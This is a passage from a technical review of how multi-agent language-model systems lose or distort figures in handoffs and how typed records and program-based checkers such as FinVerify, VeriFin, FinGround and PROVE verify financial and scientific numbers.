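Gupta tested this with 12 checks in 128 steps, slightly below the one-in-nine rate. With GPT-4.1-mini, an early burst of checks left 33.7% of the copies wrong on average, compared with 59.7% for evenly spread checks. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the early burst did worse, at 51.4% compared with 42.4%. With only 18 tasks per model, neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither model showed a distinguishable difference between late bursts and spread checks. The experiment did not test figures, because the records contained choices such as the state of a software rollout. Wrong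 figures might spread less easily, since three copies with three different numbers have no majority.

Developers can usually avoid the problem by keeping one shared copy of each checked figure and preventing agents from overwriting it.

### What gets lost in a handoff

When one agent summarises its work for another, the summary tends to preserve facts better than the conditions attached to them. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had models summarise exchanges between agents and scored what the summaries kept from 0 to 1. Restrictions and hedges, such as "not confirmed", scored about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words. The facts needed for the task stayed near 1.

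Other studies describe similar losses. In *EAIR*'s (2026) tests of business workflows, 137 of 146 first summaries dropped the manager's stated uncertainty. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives an example in which a reviewer reports a missing approval, the handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document anyway.

All three tested meaning, but figures depend on the same kind of qualifying details. If a summary keeps "$230 million" but drops "2025" or "unaudited", a later agent may attach the number to the wrong year or treat it as final. *AgentAsk* (2025) classifies 824 handoff errors, including missing units, missing conditions and names that come to refer to different things. It recommends a short check at each handoff that lists the required fields and confirms that the values are in range.

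*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) comes closest to measuring what happens to numbers. Zeng passed briefs with twelve invented facts, including quantities and deadlines, through a chain of six agents. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested. With the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of facts preserved fell between the first and sixth agents by 21.8 percentage points in ordinary prose, but by only 4.7 points in JSON with fixed fields.

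However, prose with an instruction to keep all numbers, names and codes verbatim ended with 81.7% of the facts, compared with about 75% for JSON. JSON ended lower because the small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first filled in the fields. Adding that instruction is therefore a sensible first step for a team that has to use prose.

Zeng gives no separate score for quantities, and the other experiments measured restrictions, hedges and approvals. None of them shows how often agents alter a figure in a handoff or how much typed fields would help. The recommendation that follows is therefore an inference from related results.

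### Passing figures as typed records

Suppose three agents prepare the sentence about the retailer. The first reads the annual report and writes, "Revenue was $230 million in 2025, compared with $200 million in 2024." The second shortens this to "Revenue grew by $30 million to $230 million." The third divides $30 million by $230 million and writes, "Revenue rose 13%." The first two agents made no error, but the second left out the $200 million that the third should have divided by.

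A typed record stores a figure and what it refers to in separate fields. The first agent would create the two revenue records below, and the second would add the growth rate.

| Field | `revenue_2024` | `revenue_2025` | `growth_2025` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 200 | 230 | 15 |
| Unit | $ million | $ million | % |
| Entity and scope | Retailer, whole company | Retailer, whole company | Retailer, whole company |
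| Concept | Revenue | Revenue | Change in revenue |
| Period | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
| Source | Annual report, revenue line, 2024 column | Annual report, revenue line, 2025 column | (`revenue_2025` − `revenue_2024`) ÷ `revenue_2024` |

The third agent then writes, "Revenue rose `growth_2025` because the company opened stores," and a program inserts 15%. Later agents may use or dispute a record, but they must not retype its value. The program also rejects any figure in the text that does not come from a record. For figures copied from a document, the source field should identify the exact passage, or source span, so that a checker can open it without searching.

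Fixed records preserve errors too. Zeng replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway through the chain, and the wrong name remained at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with the customer, file or other entity that an agent is working on. In 128 workflows with at least three steps, agents used the wrong entity 3% of the time in the first two steps and 28% in the third. Locking the entity at the start kept the rate below 9%. But when the experimenters planted an early error, the lock made it spread three times as much.

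A miscopied revenue figure would spread the same way, so a second agent should look up each figure before the record becomes final, ideally without seeing the recorded value, as in MARCH. If anyone later corrects the record, a program has to recalculate everything that depends on it.

The other fields need checking too. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a typed list of who was allowed to see a piece of information reduced leaks to 0 of 48 cases, but the information leaked in 44 of 48 when the list had the wrong names. Similarly, a retailer's record with the right value but the wrong period would mislead later agents. The writer can also put the right placeholder in the wrong sentence, such as one about online sales, so a final check has to compare the wording with the record's entity, concept and period.

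Records also make it easier to merge answers. Without them, an aggregator given "15%" in one draft and "13%" in another has no basis for choosing between them. Records can show that the two calculations divide by values from different years. If two records have the same entity, concept, period and unit but different values, the aggregator should check the source instead of counting votes. The aggregator must still choose which causes and explanations to keep. This is a reason to use a strong model for the job, since replacing a weak aggregator sharply reduced errors in the clinical teams.

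## Checking figures with programs and source records

Several recent systems split the work of checking figures between a language model and a program. The model identifies what each figure means, and the program tests the figure against a source or a formula. They split the work this way because a program can calculate a growth rate without error but can't determine from a sentence which year's revenue a number refers to. A language model usually can, although it sometimes gets the year wrong. The program's test is a deterministic check, which means that the same inputs always produce the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong if the model supplies a wrong input.

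### A growth rate in FinVerify

Guan and colleagues designed FinVerify, published in November 2026, to check the figures of finance agents. Suppose the question is by what percentage the retailer's revenue changed from 2024 to 2025. The agent answers 13.0%, having divided the $30 million increase by $230 million instead of $200 million. FinVerify would handle the answer in five steps:

1. A language model fills in a record of the claim, with the measure the question asks for, the agent's calculation and its operands (the numbers that go into it). Each operand comes with a word-for-word quote from the annual report and a period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis.
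2. A program looks for each quote in the evidence and tests whether it contains the number. It discards any quote that fails. If the model had invented the line about 2024 revenue, the $200 million would lose its support and the system could not accept the answer.
3. Fixed rules decide which of five protocols apply. The model has no say in this.
4. The protocols run, and where an independent formula exists, a solver tests it together with the operands and the answer.
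5. The system accepts the answer only if every applicable protocol passes. It rejects the answer if any protocol finds a violation, and otherwise abstains.

| Protocol | What it tests | The retailer's 13.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | Was the source public by the date the question sets? | Does not apply, as the question sets no date |
| Source fidelity | Does the evidence contain the numbers? | Passes |
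| Comparability | Do the numbers match in unit, entity and basis? | Passes |
| Accounting integrity | Does the agent's calculation give the stated result? | Passes, as 30 ÷ 230 is 13.0% |
| Financial-model fidelity | Did the agent use the right formula? | Fails |

The solver, Z3, determines whether a set of mathematical statements can all be true at once. Here it would receive

*x*₁ = 230, *x*₂ = 200, *g* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/*x*₂, |*g* − 0.13| ≤ 0.0013,

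where *g* is the growth rate and 0.0013 is the tolerance that FinVerify's rule gives for this answer. The first three statements make *g* equal to 0.15, which contradicts the fourth, so the system rejects the answer. It would accept 15%. The formula comes from the words "percentage change" in the question and not from the agent, which is why this check catches an error that repeating the agent's calculation would confirm.

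The check is stronger when the company has filed the relevant records. US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a machine-readable format that labels each figure with its concept, period and unit, and lists which items add up to which totals. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a model put Texas Instruments' current assets for fiscal 2025 at $8,946 million. The model had correctly added four items from the evidence, but the company's filing defines the total as the sum of five. The missing item was inventory, at $4,804 million, so the correct total was $13,750 million.

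### Results on five benchmarks

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a single language-model judge that accepted or rejected the same answers. Both used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right.

| Benchmark | Answers | Precision with no check | Judge | FinVerify | FinVerify abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trajectories | 357 | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% | 67 |
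| XBRLFiling (filed accounts) | 600 | 83.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 4 |
| FinanceBench (filings) | 67 | 67.2% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 17 |
| FinQA (passage and table) | 600 | 83.9% | 85.2% | 89.0% | 83 |
| TAT-QA (passage and table) | 600 | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 39 |

On the agent trajectories, FinVerify accepted 21 wrong answers, while the judge accepted 120. But FinVerify accepted only 69 of the 167 right answers, while the judge accepted 155. Of the 200 answers FinVerify rejected, 65 were right, so about a third of the violations it marked as proved were mistaken. It abstained on 67 answers, about half of which were right.

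Whether FinVerify improves on the judge depends on how much harm a wrong figure does. Suppose each right answer accepted adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts *c*. FinVerify then scores 69 − 21*c* and the judge 155 − 120*c*, so FinVerify is better if *c* is above about 0.87. If *c* is above about 3.3, both scores are negative, and a person should review even the answers FinVerify accepts.

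The comparison also favoured FinVerify because it had access to filing tables that the judge did not have, and because Guan and colleagues had derived its protocols from errors in the same trajectories. A judge with the same tables might have done much better.

On filed accounts, FinVerify's main advantage over the judge was that it rejected fewer correct answers. The judge accepted only four wrong answers, but it rejected 247 of the 501 correct ones. FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and rejected 17 correct ones. A solver was unnecessary here because a program could recalculate the totals.

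The benefit shrinks when the only evidence is a passage and a table. On TAT-QA, FinVerify accepted 43 of the 54 wrong numbers. On FinQA, it accepted 49 wrong answers and the judge accepted 26, but the judge also rejected 333 right ones. Without an independent record, the program can check only that the numbers appear in the text and that the arithmetic works, and wrong answers often pass both checks.

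### VeriFin and the use of filed values

FinVerify's source and accounting checks follow an earlier system. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) relies more strictly on filed records. A model proposes the measure, the formula and the items needed. A program then looks up each item by concept, period and unit, and uses the filed value even if the model extracted a different one. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a registry of standard definitions. If the program can't establish a formula or a value, VeriFin abstains.

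Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. With Qwen3-30B's answers to the XBRLFiling questions, a language-model judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones.

VeriFin's costs were false rejections and abstentions. The table shows what happened to right answers on XBRLFiling.

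| Model that answered | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 |

In the last row, VeriFin rejected 73 right answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 37 from GPT-5.5, which got nearly every question right. This is strange because all the models answered the same 600 questions, and VeriFin is supposed to work out the correct value without regard to the model's answer, so it should go wrong on roughly the same questions each time. The model's plans may have varied between runs, or the scorer may have counted some of Qwen's wrong answers as right, in which case VeriFin did better than the table shows.

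VeriFin abstained on 18% to 51% of the FinanceBench questions, depending on the model that answered. Sometimes the necessary values were in the source, but the program could not connect them to the concepts in the question. With two of the models, VeriFin accepted only ten FinanceBench answers. All ten were correct, but that result is compatible with a true precision as low as 69%.

FinVerify and VeriFin are about equally good at checking answers about filed accounts. Both systems checked the same 600 XBRLFiling answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, so their published counts can be compared. FinVerify accepted 484 right answers and one wrong one, while VeriFin accepted 455 right answers and no wrong ones.

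Any such system needs an explicit rule for rounding. Apple's revenue rose from $391,035 million in fiscal 2024 to $416,161 million in fiscal 2025, or 6.43%. VeriFin allows an error of 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal place, so it would accept 6.4%. FinVerify's formula would too, but it would reject 6%, which many writers would consider correct. The tolerance should match the precision of the answer so that the system doesn't reject figures merely for being rounded.

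A failed check can also help the agent correct itself, because the solver identifies the statements that conflict. On XBRLFiling, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first attempt when it received this information, compared with 6.5% when it received only a request to try again. Hall and colleagues measured the two rates on different subsets of answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

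### FinGround and longer answers

VeriFin checks one number at a time, while FinGround, by Guo and colleagues, handles whole paragraphs. It splits an answer into claims of six types and checks each type differently. For a calculated figure, such as a gross margin of 62.4%, it picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from table cells and recalculates the figure with a tolerance of 0.5%. A model then rewrites the claims that fail and cites the cells it used.

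| System | Source of the values | Source of the formula | When support is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFin | Filed records | Question, filing or registry | Abstains |
| FinVerify | Quotes and, where available, filed records | Question, filing or registry | Abstains |
| FinGround | Table cells found by a search | Templates | Searches again and rewrites the claim |

When GPT-4o and FinGround had the same search results on FinQA, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims were contradicted or unverifiable, compared with 3.6% of FinGround's. Removing unsupported claims made the text more reliable but did not produce more correct answers. GPT-4o answered 75.8% of the questions correctly and FinGround 75.1%.

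Guo and colleagues also tested a version that deleted failed claims instead of rewriting them. The rate of unsupported claims stayed at 3.6%, but accuracy fell to 70.2%. Rewriting kept accuracy about five points higher than deletion did, but it introduced a new error in 4.1% of the rewritten claims. A developer who chooses rewriting should therefore run the checks again on the new text.

When 24 analysts at one firm used FinGround for four weeks, they reported 27 errors it had missed. More than half involved calculated figures whose inputs lay outside the passages the search had found, so the formula templates lacked the numbers they needed.

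### What models and fixed rules miss on their own

Without such tools, most models in Panda's test with planted errors also flagged nearly all the unaltered statements. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 41 of the 43, though its arithmetic was right in 39 of those. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that the stated total for current assets was $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion was in items that the shortened statement did not list.

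A calculator would have confirmed the mismatch, so it would not have prevented this false alarm. The models needed to recognise that the list was incomplete. Panda's prompt may have contributed, because it instructed models to check simplified sums that do not always hold.

A program can make the same mistake. Panda wrote one with 15 rules that always held in the unaltered statements, such as assets equaling liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms but found only 52.8% of the planted errors. With 30 rules, it found every error but also flagged every unaltered statement. One of the added rules compared capital expenditure with all cash used for investing, which also includes acquisitions and other items.

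In the test's full set, 97.8% of the statements contained an error, so a program that always answered "error" would have been 97.8% accurate. Some planted errors were also easy to spot, because a value like $534.66 million stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Zero false alarms on 43 statements is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 8%. An evaluation of checkers needs many unaltered statements, and the planted errors have to follow the same format as the rest of the document.

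Good calibration, meaning raising an alarm only when something is wrong, also did not carry over between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every unaltered statement, so developers should repeat the test whenever they change the model.

### When the check starts from a wrong reading

Most of the remaining risk lies in the step where the model assigns a meaning to a number. In two of VeriFin's false rejections, the solver worked correctly but the figures had been misinterpreted. In one, the program compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with records for fiscal 2026. In the other, it treated the net value of a company's property as the gross value and subtracted depreciation again.

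The same kind of mistake can also let a wrong figure pass. Suppose the retailer's revenue was $180 million in 2023, and an agent calculates growth for 2025 as 11.1% by using the figures for 2023 and 2024. If the extracting model labels those figures 2024 and 2025, every check based on the text passes, because the quotes are genuine, the units match and the formula is right. Checking against a filed record for 2025 would reveal the error. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often their model assigned a wrong period or unit.

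A quote can be genuine and still not support the claim next to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, therefore uses a program to check whether the quote appears word for word in the guideline, and a language model to judge separately whether it fully supports the claim.

Many fields have no equivalent of filed company accounts, though official statistics come close. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that a model attach the identifier of an official record to each number it writes. The program that displays the text compares each number with its record and marks it as verified only if they match. Numbers without an identifier stay unmarked, so a model that omits identifiers produces few verified figures but no false marks.

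Whoever sets the rule decides what counts as a match. The official figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7%. A rule that allows rounding to whole numbers would verify "6%", but a stricter one would not. More importantly, the protocol compares only the value, so it prevents value errors in marked figures but can miss binding errors. If a model wrote "Inflation in the Philippines was 5.7%" and attached the record for economic growth, the protocol would still mark the number.

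### Checks outside finance

Scientific and technical figures often have no filed record, but they have to obey rules that a program can test:

- **Units.** *Decidable By Construction* (2026) describes a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, that keeps track of units. It accepts a formula that subtracts mass times acceleration from a force, but rejects one that uses velocity in place of acceleration.
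- **Recalculation.** In *LabFactory* (2026), a model extracts values from a patient's notes and a program applies one of 55 clinical formulas. If a unit or value looks implausible, the model has to extract it again.
- **Bounds.** An absolute temperature must be above zero, and no heat engine can exceed the theoretical limit on its efficiency.
- **Conservation.** Mass, energy and momentum must balance.

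The last two come from instructions for a language-model grader in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), but a program could apply them when the quantities are available as structured data.

Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) points out that a unit check can't detect a missing factor of 4π, because the factor has no unit. The retailer's growth rate has no unit either, so 13% would pass as easily as 15%.

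*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) reports tests of PROVE, a system that checks the tables in clinical trial reports. A language model interprets the row and column labels, and programs do all the numerical checks. If a table reports that 12 of 80 patients, or 18%, had a side effect, the program calculates 15% and reports the mismatch. Other checks compare related tables or test whether a subgroup is larger than the group it belongs to.

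Lu and colleagues generated ten sets of reports for an imaginary cancer trial and planted 15 errors in each. When the labels used the expected wording, the programs found every error without a language model. When the labels used different words for the same things, the best version without a language model found 58.8% of the errors, and the version with GPT-5.2 found 99.3%. Both versions ran the same numerical checks, so the gain came entirely from interpreting the labels.

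Seven biostatisticians, who each reviewed one set for 15 minutes to an hour, found 46.7% of the errors on average. A full human review would take longer, so this is not a fair estimate of what one would find. PROVE also has rules for every type of error that was planted. The test shows that a model can connect unfamiliar tables to the right checks, but not how many errors in real reports those checks would cover.

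Checking that code runs is a much weaker test. Tian and Zhang, in *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of GPT-3.5 agents write programs to calculate how an elastic plate deforms. On one task, a team that could run its code wrote a program that ran in all 40 attempts, but never got a correct solution. On harder tasks, a few results looked right but relied on a wrong formula for stress, and none of the agents reviewing the code noticed.

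Testing the agents' formula on a case with a known answer would have exposed the error. For a strip of the same material pulled along its length, the formula gives a stress about 20% too high. A unit check would have missed this, because both terms of the formula have the units of stress. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, but testing a known case takes little effort and works with any model.

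### What remains for agents

Programs can take over copying, arithmetic, unit conversion and comparison with records. Agents still have to decide what the question means, which entity and period a figure belongs to, and which definition applies. A program can test some of these decisions against records, if records exist. If not, a second agent should independently read the period, unit and scope from the source.

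The words around the figures also need checking. FinVerify's numerical checks would accept the 15% in "Revenue rose 15% as shoppers moved online" without testing the stated cause. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find misused terms, false statements and broken chains of reasoning in financial texts, and scores this separately from looking up and calculating figures. Models with similar overall scores had different strengths, so the best model for extracting figures may not be the best one for checking the text.

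Some errors involve both words and numbers. In one trajectory that Guan and colleagues examined, an agent reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years. It called this the majority and concluded that the schedule reduced near-term pressure on Apple's cash. A program can establish that 43.3% is less than half, but an agent has to notice that the conclusion about cash depends on that comparison.
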